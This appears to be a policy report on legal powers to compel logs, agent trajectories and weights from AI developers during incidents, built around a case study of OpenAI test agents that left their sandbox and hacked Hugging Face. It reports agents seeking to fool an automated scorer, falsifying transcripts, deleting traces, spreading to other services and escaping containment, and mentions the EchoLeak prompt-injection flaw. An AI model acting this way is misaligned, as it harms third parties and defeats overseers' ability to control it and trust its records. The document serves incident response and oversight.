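# Compelling Logs, Weights and Technical Information from AI Developers During an Incident

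## What governments need from an AI developer in an emergency, and how legal demands work

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. This definition comes from the OECD, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) builds on it. When an incident is serious and still unfolding, public authorities need to know what the system did and what it could do next, but they rarely have this information themselves. Chatham House, a London policy institute, pointed out in *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) that most of the data on what AI systems can do and how they fail is privately held.

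The evidence may be held by the model's developer or by a deployer. The developer trained the model and controls its weights, the numerical parameters that make it up. A deployer uses or offers the model in its own product or operations. Some companies are both. A bank that runs an assistant on another company's model is a deployer. It will have records of what the assistant did inside the bank, but it usually cannot examine the model itself.

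A government can ask an AI developer to provide evidence voluntarily or legally require it to do so. An information demand is any legally binding order to hand over records, answer questions or give access. Authorities in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom issue these orders under many statutes and call them by several names, including subpoenas, information notices and warrants.

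### What an authority has to find out

In an emergency, a government first needs to know which model is involved, whether it is still acting, whom it has reached, whether anyone has copied its weights, and what would stop it.

A product name doesn't identify the exact system involved in an incident, because developers update models without changing the product's name and surround each model with scaffolding, the software that passes it instructions and connects it to tools. Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to give the exact model and system version, because investigators need it to group incidents that involve the same system and to reconstruct what happened. An authority can also use the version to find out who else is running the same system and warn them.

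An authority investigating a system that has stopped can wait some weeks for a good answer, but if the system is still acting, a good answer next week may be useless. Outsiders may struggle to tell whether it is still acting. The first signs of an AI emergency would probably resemble an ordinary outage or security failure, according to the forum essay *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, and a malfunction could spread across connected networks in minutes.

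The people and organisations that the system has reached need to know this so that they can change passwords or disconnect machines. They are also a source of evidence, because their own logs may hold traces of the system's activity that the developer never had.

If a model's weights have been copied, the developer can shut down its own service but cannot stop the copies running elsewhere. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) warned in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that a leak or theft of a powerful model's weights could significantly undermine the US government's ability to respond. Some developers publish their weights, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, judged in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (CNAS, 2025) that nobody could realistically take back a dangerous capability after such a release.

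How to stop a system depends on the kind of failure. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates accidents, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to supervise, from cases where a system works against efforts to control it. For accidents, it recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic cut-offs prepared in advance, like trading halts on stock exchanges. For a system that resists control, it recommends escalating in steps, from closer monitoring up to shutting down networks and data centres, and warns that dormant copies may survive on other devices. To choose among these measures, an official has to know which computers, accounts and permissions the system depends on. Delay reduces the options. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) cautions that containment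 may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

### Logs, agent trajectories and weights

Logs are time-stamped records of what a model received, produced and did, and of activity in the systems around it. They matter most for AI agents, which take actions such as browsing the web, running code or buying things. According to Ezell and colleagues, the log of an agent's model covers the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, outside material such as web pages, the model's reasoning text, and its final outputs and actions. The scaffolding, which is the software around the model, also generates logs, including requests to other software and the results of safety filters. Identifiers for the user, session and component let an investigator match these records to one another. Separate network logs show which machines exchanged data,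 when, and how much.

An agent trajectory is the ordered record of an agent's inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and results during a task. A tool call is the agent's instruction to another program, for instance to open a page or send a message. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed, shows why the full sequence is useful. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Public information does not show whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden text from a genuine request, or distinguished the two and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues write that, to find out, investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning and the outputs. The reasoning text is not fully reliable evidence, since it does not always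 match the process that produced an action.

Weights are the numerical parameters of a trained model, stored in files that anyone with suitable hardware and software can use to run it. Logs provide evidence of past events, but with access to the weights an investigator can also run experiments, putting the same model in the same situation again with one detail changed. Reading the numbers directly is much less useful. Ortega (2025), in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, noted that no tool could yet reliably extract the reasons for a model's output from its internals, and recommended some internal access chiefly to speed up tests of behaviour.

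In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The research organisation METR then called for independent experts to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and analyse training data, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### The five parts of a demand

Any information demand has a trigger, a scope, a response deadline, a penalty and a means of enforcement. A legal power can be strong on one of these and nearly useless on another.

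The *trigger* is whatever must be true before the authority may act: a suspected crime, a suspected breach of a rule, a declared emergency, or simply the company's membership in a supervised industry. Urgency alone is not enough. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* explains that when President Biden sought to compel disclosures from AI developers in 2023, he had to identify a power that the Constitution or Congress had already given him. An authority may also need the logs to prove the very thing that would entitle it to them. Officials cannot rely on an agreed industry definition of an emergency either, since Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response.

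*Reach* covers whom the authority may address, what it may ask for, and where the material may be. A power to demand documents may not oblige an engineer to answer questions, and a power to demand both documents and answers may not oblige the developer to let anyone run the model. Location matters less when the law is based on who controls the data. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime requires its parties to be able to secure data in a person's "possession or control", which includes data stored elsewhere. Powers that work quickly sometimes cover few organizations. The US cybersecurity agency CISA can issue emergency directives that require compliance within hours or days, and in 2024 it gave federal civilian agencies two days to disconnect a vulnerable remote-access product. CNAS notes that these directives bind the agencies and companies that run systems for them, but not private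 industry at large.

The *response deadline* is the date by which the developer must answer the demand. Some laws set it, and others let the authority choose. Developers may ask for an extension or object that the request is too broad, so evidence may arrive after the original deadline.

The *penalty* is the punishment for refusing, most often a fine. *Enforcement* is how the authority gets the material anyway, usually by going to court for an order or by searching the premises. In an emergency, the threat of a large fine may persuade a company to comply, but if it refuses, fining it the following year won't get investigators the logs this week. The Council of Europe's explanatory report on the Convention advises on a similar choice when data may disappear. It says that an order to preserve the data is quicker and less disruptive than a search when the holder is a reputable business, but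 that a search is safer when the holder is untrustworthy and might disobey the order.

### Other ways for information to reach a government

A reporting duty obliges a company to tell the authorities about an incident without being asked. *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, summarises one set of such commitments, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories report the timeline, the harm, the affected parties, the chain of events, the model's involvement, corrective actions and the root cause. They have 2 to 15 days to report, depending on severity, then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution. The company writes this account itself, and it first judges whether the event counts as an incident. Ortega therefore proposes notification within 24 hours of discovery and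 a separate "intelligence-gathering" authority, which an agency could use afterwards to obtain documents, extensive access to the model's behaviour and some access to its internals.

An examination power is a regulator's standing right to inspect a supervised firm's records and systems without first suspecting a breach. Nuclear regulators go further and place resident inspectors at plants. Wasil and colleagues likewise proposed placing auditors with privileged access to security-relevant information at AI companies whose systems bear on national security. In an emergency, the government would not have to argue about whether the conditions for access had been met, and the inspectors would already know the site.

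A preservation demand requires a company to keep records, but the authority needs a further legal step to see them. Under the Convention on Cybercrime, such an order lasts as long as necessary, up to 90 days, and national law may allow renewal. It applies only to data that already exist, so it doesn't help if the developer never kept a log or has already deleted it on schedule. Because preservation intrudes so little, it is a natural first step, and the Council of Europe accepts that countries need not apply all the safeguards, such as a judge's supervision, that suit more invasive powers.

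Voluntary sharing can be faster than all of these, but the company sets the terms. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to analyse the Hugging Face intrusion, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Redwood Research, which took no payment, listed OpenAI's own investigation process among the subjects out of scope. An invited reviewer has little power to override such limits. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, criticised the UK's heavy reliance on voluntary commitments and concluded that the government lacked the powers to intervene in a crisis, according to Whittaker in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*.

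### Elapsed time

The response deadline is the number that statutes advertise. Elapsed time is the one that matters in an emergency: the time from the start of the incident until the authority has information it can use. With no overlap between steps, it is a sum:

*elapsed time = noticing + choosing and approving a power + serving the demand + waiting for the answer + enforcing it after a refusal + analysing what arrives*

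Noticing starts when the incident does, and the authority may be the last to find out. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI itself detected suspicious activity six days after the last day of the break-in. Choosing and approving a power takes time because lawyers must find one whose trigger fits the incident, and an official and perhaps a judge must sign. Serving the demand on the right legal entity is quick at home but can be slow abroad. Enforcement adds no time if the developer complies, but may take longer than all the other stages if it doesn't.

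The need for analysis is easy to overlook. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records that, with OpenAI's cooperation, three investigators worked on the company's premises over a total of six days to understand roughly one week of agent behaviour.

Suppose an authority learns of an incident after one day, takes another day to approve and serve a demand, allows seven days for the answer and needs six days to analyze it. It would have usable findings on day 15. If the developer instead sends records as it finds them, starting two days after service, analysts can start on day 4, do five days' work by the time the last records arrive on day 9, and finish on day 10. If the developer refuses the demand and a court takes two weeks to resolve the dispute, the findings in the first case would be delayed from day 15 to day 29.

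Other steps can overlap too. Officials can send a preservation demand while lawyers are still choosing the main legal power, and get informal answers from an engineer by telephone before the formal deadline. Government lawyers can draft a court application in case the developer refuses. Governments can also do some of the work before an incident, and CNAS recommends playbooks that map their available powers to particular AI risks. The forum proposal *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* emphasises securing logs and recording model versions in the first six hours and verification in the next eighteen, within one continuous effort. Officials must still approve a demand before serving it and receive records before analysing them.

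These steps may be too slow for the fastest incidents, however they are arranged. Gruetzemacher argues that some kinds of loss of control could happen too fast for humans to decide how to respond, so containment should work even when detection and verification work poorly. On that view, an authority should sometimes cut a system off before demanding the logs.

### The standard request

Powers with different triggers and deadlines are hard to compare in the abstract, so we check each one against the same five items, the standard request.

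| Item | Main use |
|---|---|
| Agent trajectories and network logs for the previous 72 hours | Establishing what the system did, whether it is still acting, and whether large files such as weights left the developer's network |
| A list of affected systems and accounts | Warning those whom the system has reached and finding further evidence |
| The model's version, permissions and safeguards | Identifying the model and what it can touch |
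| An engineer to answer questions | Interpreting the records and finding out what would stop the system |
| Supervised access to the weights | Re-running events and testing what the model might do next |

Some of these items fit within existing legal powers more easily than others. Logs already exist, so an ordinary demand for documents may cover them. The list of affected systems may not exist until someone compiles it, so the government needs a power to require answers as well as records. A request for the engineer's time is a request for testimony or assistance. Access to the weights is furthest from what most document laws were written to cover. The request is for supervised access, on the developer's premises or through a controlled connection, because each extra copy of the weights is another that could be stolen.

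Asking for 72 hours of logs is a compromise. A narrow window is quicker to search and easier to defend as proportionate, but it can miss the start of a slow incident. A 72-hour window counted back from the day OpenAI detected suspicious activity would have missed the break-in at Hugging Face entirely, and an authority would have had to ask again for older logs.

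## How fast an AI incident moves: OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026

Both companies and several outside groups have published timelines of the break-in at Hugging Face, some to the minute, so we can work out how much time an authority would have had. Hugging Face hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. The agents that attacked it ran on two OpenAI models: GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells, and a research prototype that it never meant to release. OpenAI was testing both on ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off. The agents left their test environment, reached the public internet and looked for ways to cheat on the test. Times are in UTC.

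### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI held the earliest evidence of the incident. In its technical report of 26 August, it traced the agents' use of Hugging Face accounts back to 13 May. On that day, an agent in a training run was looking for a missing file and tried a Hugging Face access token that someone had left exposed online. At 20:04 on 26 May, an agent wrote a file to a Hugging Face account. Around that date, an internal team at OpenAI noticed agents leaving messages for one another and getting internet access they should not have had.

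On 27 June a monitoring tool detected unusual scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Late on 4 July, agent activity knocked out an internal server. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July. They found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the server, took it offline and preserved its storage. The leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant the messages between agents were, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

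The published timelines include no notice to any government body during these eight weeks. A regulator with a standing examination power might have found the June alert, but one that had to suspect a breach before acting would have had no basis for suspicion.

### The break-in

The agents had internet access again by 00:06 on 8 July. At 09:41 on 10 July, one of them shared 14 working Hugging Face tokens with the others. At 04:38 on 11 July, a Saturday, agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face's servers, and by 16:07 they were running commands there. According to OpenAI, they went from running code in one process to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

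METR estimates that about 700 agents took part. Their activity peaked on 11 July and had dropped sharply by the next morning, partly because many of the test runs had ended and partly because the attack was not achieving the agents' goals. Nobody at OpenAI had intervened. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs about 17,600 actions, the first at 02:28 on 9 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage that puts the last action at 14:14 on 13 July.

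Hugging Face based this reconstruction largely on records from outside OpenAI. Its investigators recovered the agents' logs from a sandbox (a rented computing environment) that the agents had taken over at a third company, and matched them to Hugging Face's own platform logs. Only OpenAI had the agents' reasoning text and the weights.

### Two companies investigate the same attack

Nobody has published the hour at which Hugging Face detected the incident. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, puts the detection "earlier this week". The company also promised that serious alerts would now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that a weekend alert had taken longer.

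The company used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 logged events from the attack, finishing in hours what it said would usually take days. Its first attempt failed because the commercial models it tried refused to process real attack commands, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. Government analysts examining an agent's logs could face the same refusals, so they would need a suitable model ready beforehand.

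By 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent system had attacked it and had reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was responsible. An official who asked that day whether the attacker was still active would have heard that Hugging Face had removed it, although agents were still running inside OpenAI.

At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about suspicious activity in the company's research network. At 14:43, agents were reading 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, from an OpenAI system. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on another service and contacted Hugging Face to have them cancelled. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had used them. That is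 how OpenAI learned that its agents were the attacker, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which reconstructs the events from a talk the company gave at a security conference in August. OpenAI has not published the time of this discovery.

Accounts of these dates conflict. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI realised its agent was the source after reading the notice of 16 July, and four, including Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf, said the companies first communicated on 20 July, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. OpenAI replied that the reporting contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them. In its later report, OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data, and realised on 20 July that its agent was the source. Depending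 on which account is right, OpenAI told the public one day or up to five days after it knew. The public accounts cannot settle this, but internal messages from that week probably could.

| Period | Who held the main records | Who knew that an OpenAI model was responsible | What authorities knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May to 7 July | OpenAI | Some OpenAI staff knew of misbehaving agents; none is on record as linking them to Hugging Face | Nothing on record |
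| 8 to 15 July | OpenAI, Hugging Face and the third company's customer | Nobody on record | Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July; the exact date is not public |
| 16 to 19 July | The same, with Hugging Face's reconstruction under way | Disputed: OpenAI dates its discovery to 20 July, Reuters' sources to 16 July | Law enforcement knew of an attack by an unidentified model |
| 20 July | The same, and the two companies began comparing evidence | OpenAI and Hugging Face | No further notice on record |
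| 21 to 23 July | The same | Everyone, after OpenAI's announcement | The White House technology adviser had received a briefing by 23 July |

An authority could not have sent a demand to the right company until somebody identified the developer. According to OpenAI's dates, that happened twelve days after the agents reached the internet, when the attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week.

### Voluntary disclosure in the first days

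OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack. Two days later it was still unclear which parts of the US government had heard from the company directly. The FBI declined to comment to The National (2026), and neither the Office of the National Cyber Director nor OpenAI had answered its questions by publication. Rozen reported for Reuters that a White House official said the same day that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation. The official did not say who had briefed him or when. *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to Reuters' sources, the FBI had heard of the attack before OpenAI noticed what its agents were doing, which would mean that the government first learned of it from the victim, Hugging Face.

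No public account mentions a subpoena, warrant or other binding order to OpenAI in July. Criminal investigators often keep such orders secret, so one may exist, but everything OpenAI is known to have disclosed in the first days was voluntary. OpenAI may have had no duty to report the break-in. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the state laws on reporting AI incidents arguably did not cover it. The earliest binding demands to become public appear to be the Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas, which the agency confirmed in October.

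Voluntary disclosure left basic questions open for weeks. Arnold and Llerena listed some in July: how long detection had taken, whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before, and whether any of the harm was continuing. OpenAI did not answer the first two in detail until 26 August, 36 days after its announcement. An order served on 21 July could have required both answers by the next day, since the alerts of 27 June and 5 July were already in the company's records.

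### How complete was OpenAI's account?

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. OpenAI left out the June and early July alerts, although it acknowledged in August that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. In the first statement, it also wrote that the models had gone after Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. After reading the transcripts, METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The motive affects what an official would expect the agents to attack next. Agents looking for solutions would go where the solutions are stored, while agents trying to fool a scorer have a reason to tamper with logs and grading systems.

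OpenAI's account of how far the activity had spread also changed. On 28 July it reported that agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and "a few" more in other evaluations. Over the following weeks, outside researchers found further activity, on a dormant German wiki and on RubyGems, a software package repository. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI's employees learned their AI was responsible for the RubyGems activity only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had found it. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) carried that report on 17 September, along with a new finding about May.

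Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, made the finding. He told Reuters that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and used them, from 13 May, to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. He and others who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were testing the company's network for ways in. Tom Hegel of the security firm SentinelOne and Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective agreed that OpenAI's agents were responsible for the activity. Wiedermann-Moeller argued that OpenAI could have prevented the July break-in if it had caught this behaviour in May.

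OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had disclosed the 13 May event in its August report and had privately told Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller flagged. The reply is only partly convincing. The report describes an agent using an exposed token on 13 May to look for a file, but the researchers say the probing went beyond this. OpenAI's list of key events also gives 26 May as the date of the earliest confirmed file written to an outside platform. If the files Wiedermann-Moeller found count as the same kind of action, that date is 13 days too late. Neither side found evidence that the May probing got into Hugging Face's systems or was part of the July attack.

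More evidence appeared a week later in Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*. Researchers had followed chains of links the agents had created on a public link-shortening site and decoded more than 80,000 pieces of attack code. The links had stayed online for over two months. Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched its own findings and that it had revoked the exposed credentials in July, but it had not known about the list of links. The researchers told Hugging Face on 21 September and OpenAI on 24 September.

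OpenAI seems not to have known everything its agents had done, but none of this shows that it hid what it did know. It published the warnings it had missed, brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings, and gave METR and Redwood Research more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. An authority could reasonably have relied on OpenAI's account of the events it had investigated, but not on its word that there were no others.

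A demand should therefore ask for raw logs. An order to describe all related incidents would have produced only what OpenAI had noticed by then, while raw logs might have let someone else notice the rest. Investigators should also collect records from victims and from the services that agents pass through, and check raw transcripts against them, because METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. No one independent had checked OpenAI's report as a whole, since METR and Redwood Research did not see it before publication and had not agreed to confirm its claims.

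### Slower incidents and faster controls

Other incidents last longer or come to light later. The wiki entry *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)* reports that a single operator used two AI platforms to attack nine government targets in Mexico over about seven weeks. Gambit Security, a security firm, disclosed the campaign after recovering the attacker's materials. The probing of 13 May was brief, but nearly four months passed before anyone outside OpenAI identified it. In both cases an investigation depends on whether the AI company still has logs from months earlier, and a response deadline of a week or two would do investigators little harm.

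OpenAI stated in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. In July, responders took more than five and a half hours from the alert to begin stopping the runs. But the system depends on someone giving the order, so it would not have helped on 27 June, when the on-call staff knew which evaluation was responsible and chose to let it run, or between 8 and 19 July, when nobody at OpenAI is on record as knowing there was anything to halt. It also cannot stop programs that agents have already installed on other companies' machines.

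### What had to be known in minutes, hours, days and weeks

Responders needed to know within minutes whether the agents were still acting and what would stop them. On 19 July, agents were reading OpenAI's secrets less than three hours after the alert. No authority could have drafted and served a demand in that time, so OpenAI's own staff had to supply the answers and could, at best, have telephoned officials.

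Hugging Face needed to know within hours which of its accounts and credentials the agents held. About 19 hours passed between the agents sharing the 14 tokens and the first extraction of internal data, and a warning during that time might have let Hugging Face cancel the tokens in time. After the first break-in, it had under 13 hours before the agents controlled much more. It also needed to know within hours who the developer was, because until someone knew that, nobody could ask OpenAI to stop the runs.

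Officials could have waited a few days to learn exactly which models were involved, who else was running them, and whether any related version was still active. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the prototype's model family and locked its weights by 23 July, then found one more version running and shut it down on 29 July. GPT-5.6 Sol had paying customers, so officials would also have wanted to know that week whether the commercial version could do what the test version had done. OpenAI said the commercial version runs with safeguards that the company had switched off for the test.

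It took weeks to establish why the agents acted as they did, which warnings OpenAI missed and whether its account was complete. An authority could have waited until September for that analysis, provided the evidence survived. But both companies rebuilt compromised machines during their clean-up, which can destroy evidence unless someone copies it first, and the agents had tried to delete some of their own traces. The authority would therefore have needed to get a preservation demand to OpenAI within hours of learning that the company was involved.

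## What logs, weights and technical records can show, and how quickly they can be handed over

AI companies delete many records automatically, often after 30 days, and some customers have contracts under which the developer never stores their prompts. Even a preservation demand served within hours may therefore come too late for some records, so an authority has to know which record contains the information it needs and which company has it. The times in this table are rough estimates for a company that cooperates and still has the material.

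| Record | Question it helps to answer | Usual holder | Time to hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | What did people ask for, and what did the model produce? | Developer, cloud host or deployer, depending on the contract | Hours for a named account |
| Agent trajectories | What did the agent do, in what order, and why? | Whoever ran the agent | Hours for a few runs, weeks for a complete set |
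| Tool and network logs | Which outside systems did it reach, and did large files leave? | Developer, deployer, cloud host, tool suppliers and victims | Hours from one company, days from several |
| Account records | Who was using the model, and who needs a warning? | Developer, cloud host or deployer | Hours |
| System prompts and safeguard settings | What instructions, permissions and limits did the model have? | Developer and deployer | Minutes to hours |
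| Training and evaluation records | Why did it behave this way, and do other models share the fault? | Developer | Days to weeks |
| Weights | What would the model do in other circumstances? | Developer, sometimes with copies on a cloud host's machines | Under an hour to copy, days or more to put to use |

### Prompts and outputs

Prompts and outputs show whether someone asked for the harmful act or an ordinary request went wrong. Many deployers reach a model through an API, a connection between their software and the developer's. OpenAI stores monitoring logs of API use, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same limit for API use of the company's Claude models. If automated safety systems flag a conversation, Anthropic can keep it for up to two years and its safety scores for up to seven.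 An investigator who asks for these records in the third year may therefore get only the scores.

Thirty days easily covers the 72 hours of logs in the standard request, but not something like the seven-week campaign against Mexican government bodies, whose first prompts would have been deleted before it ended unless a safety system had flagged them. Both companies make an exception for data that the law requires them to keep, so a binding preservation demand can stop the deletion. It may also save a chat that a user has deleted, because according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a deleted consumer chat disappears from the user's history immediately but can remain in back-end storage for up to 30 days.

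Zero-retention contracts, under which the developer does not store prompts or responses after processing a request, are a bigger obstacle. Anthropic stopped offering them by default for its strongest models on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. But many customers in regulated industries found it hard to use models that retained their data, and the company has partly reversed the change. As of November, it offered eligible businesses temporary zero retention on its Fable models, according to its *Covered Models*.

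The replacement for that temporary offer leaves the evidence with the customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes monitoring data stored in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys, with alerts sent directly to the customer's staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, in which OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert but cannot read the conversation behind it. An authority that demanded the prompts from OpenAI would get little more than that category and severity. It would have to ask the customer for the rest, which is a problem if the customer is the suspect.

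Developers can turn retention back on. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from specific customers when it needs to investigate severe risks, but it gives them advance written notice, which could alert a suspect.

Zero retention also has exceptions that an investigator can use. Anthropic keeps files uploaded through one of its services until the customer deletes them, regardless of the contract. At OpenAI, zero retention does not cover saved conversations or agents that the company hosts, and their stored data remains until someone deletes it.

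The developer may not have the logs even when they exist. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the cloud company processes the customer's data on Amazon's Bedrock service and one of Google's two Claude services, while Anthropic processes it on Microsoft's Foundry service. A demand about the same Claude model could therefore need to go to Amazon, Google or Anthropic, depending on the service. In its zero-retention mode, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, does not write requests or responses to durable storage or share them with the developer.

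### Agent trajectories, tool logs and network logs

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an agent incident into faults in the system, circumstances of use, and errors the agent made during the task. In their scheme, a user's prompt helps identify only the circumstances of use, while the model's reasoning text, actions and timestamps help identify all three, so the standard request starts with trajectories.

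The approximately 1,300 trajectories METR received from the Hugging Face attack had gaps. They included start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those timestamps in the time available, so METR estimated them and checked its method against exact times for 20 tool calls. Most of the trajectories were also missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because resetting an agent's container, the isolated environment it works in, wiped its recent history. METR estimated that it had slightly over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on their shared message board. That was plenty to understand the attack, but not enough to prove that a particular agent never touched a particular system.

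In one transcript that agents falsified, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST" because a hidden background process had substituted another command. The cases METR found were easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Agents that deleted log files inside their own containers recognised that the evaluator probably had another copy, and METR did. A log is most trustworthy when the system writes it somewhere the agent cannot reach. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the machines that ran it, so METR could not rule out late deletions.

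Tool and network logs are sometimes the only record of what happened on the systems an AI agent acted on. Ezell and colleagues cite an agent with remote access to a user's computer that made unintended changes and left the machine unusable. In such a case, the logs that show the damage may be on the user's machine. Outside tools also have their own deletion rules, and OpenAI discards the files in its hosted containers when the containers expire. Network logs can also be hard to read. According to the Hugging Face timeline that Schneier quotes, the agents had split and encrypted their attack code, and investigators deciphered most of it.

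No standard retention period covers these internal logs. OpenAI and Anthropic publish retention policies for customer data, but an official cannot infer from them how far back a research network's records go. The authority should ask the developer how long it keeps those records in its first telephone call.

### Account records, settings and training records

Account records include names, billing details and usage statistics. OpenAI treats these as system data, separate from customers' content, so it can keep them even under a zero-retention contract. US law protects them less than the text of users' messages. They quickly show whom to warn, but they are less reliable for identifying who is responsible because, according to Anthropic, some attempted misuse involves credentials stolen from business customers.

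Anthropic logs each time an employee reads a conversation kept under the 30-day rule for its strongest models, and the reviewers cannot alter the log. This log could help establish what the company knew by showing when an employee first read the flagged conversation.

System prompts, the standing instructions for a model, are short and quick to send, but the authority may receive the current version instead of the one in use during the incident. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok made it bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. An investigator who saw only the corrected prompt would have missed the cause. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping a log of changes with each model version, including changes to the surrounding software. The authority should also ask the deployer, which may have added its own instructions and given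 the agent access to accounts or tools.

The safeguard settings handed over likewise have to be the ones used in the run itself. METR thought the hacking filters OpenAI had switched off for the ExploitGym runs would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, although it did not test this. An official deciding whether to restrict the commercial version of GPT-5.6 Sol would care a great deal that the filters were off.

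Training and evaluation records take longer to interpret. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that the company suspected several changes, each apparently beneficial on its own, had combined to cause the problem. A developer may need time to work out which training change mattered, and an outside authority working from the training documents will need longer.

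Evaluation records can be useful sooner. The ExploitGym paper estimated that 30% to 40% of its target programs could not be exploited in the intended way, and METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. Officials who knew this could have asked OpenAI which other tests contained impossible tasks and had those tests checked first. Less is public about how the prototype was trained, because OpenAI removed some details from METR's published report, citing intellectual property. Documents that a developer already keeps for regulators, such as descriptions of training methods and test results, are the obvious place to start.

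### Why weights come later

Weights contain no history of what a model did. They are the same before and after an attack unless the developer has retrained the model. An official could not tell from even a perfect copy whether an agent was running, which accounts it had taken over, or whether someone else also had a copy, though logs might show all of this.

Size is not the main obstacle to a transfer. Take a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes:

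*1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes = 16 trillion bits*

*16 trillion bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes*

At one gigabit a second, the same transfer would take nearly four and a half hours. Both figures assume the connection runs at full speed throughout. A thief with the faster connection would also need only 27 minutes, so getting the network logs, which could reveal such a transfer, is more urgent on the first day than getting the weights.

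Running the model is harder. If each AI chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, the weights alone fill eleven chips, and processing a conversation takes more memory. The authority would also need the developer's software for dividing the work among the chips, and staff who know how to use it.

To repeat an incident, investigators need the original runtime environment as well as the same model version, as Ezell and colleagues specify. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI removed from its research environment the package server that the agents had exploited. This was sensible, but someone would now have to rebuild the server to re-run the incident faithfully. Running a single copy of the model would also reveal little about how 700 agents behaved together.

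Containing a model can leave investigators unable to use its weights. After OpenAI locked away the prototype, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, METR could not query it, even while working inside the company. OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. METR could read what the prototype had done but could not test what it would do if, for example, the task were possible. OpenAI kept the weights in restricted storage, so such tests may still be feasible. An authority should ask the developer to keep a sealed copy of the exact version, and should decide later who may run it.

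### Four ways to give access to a model

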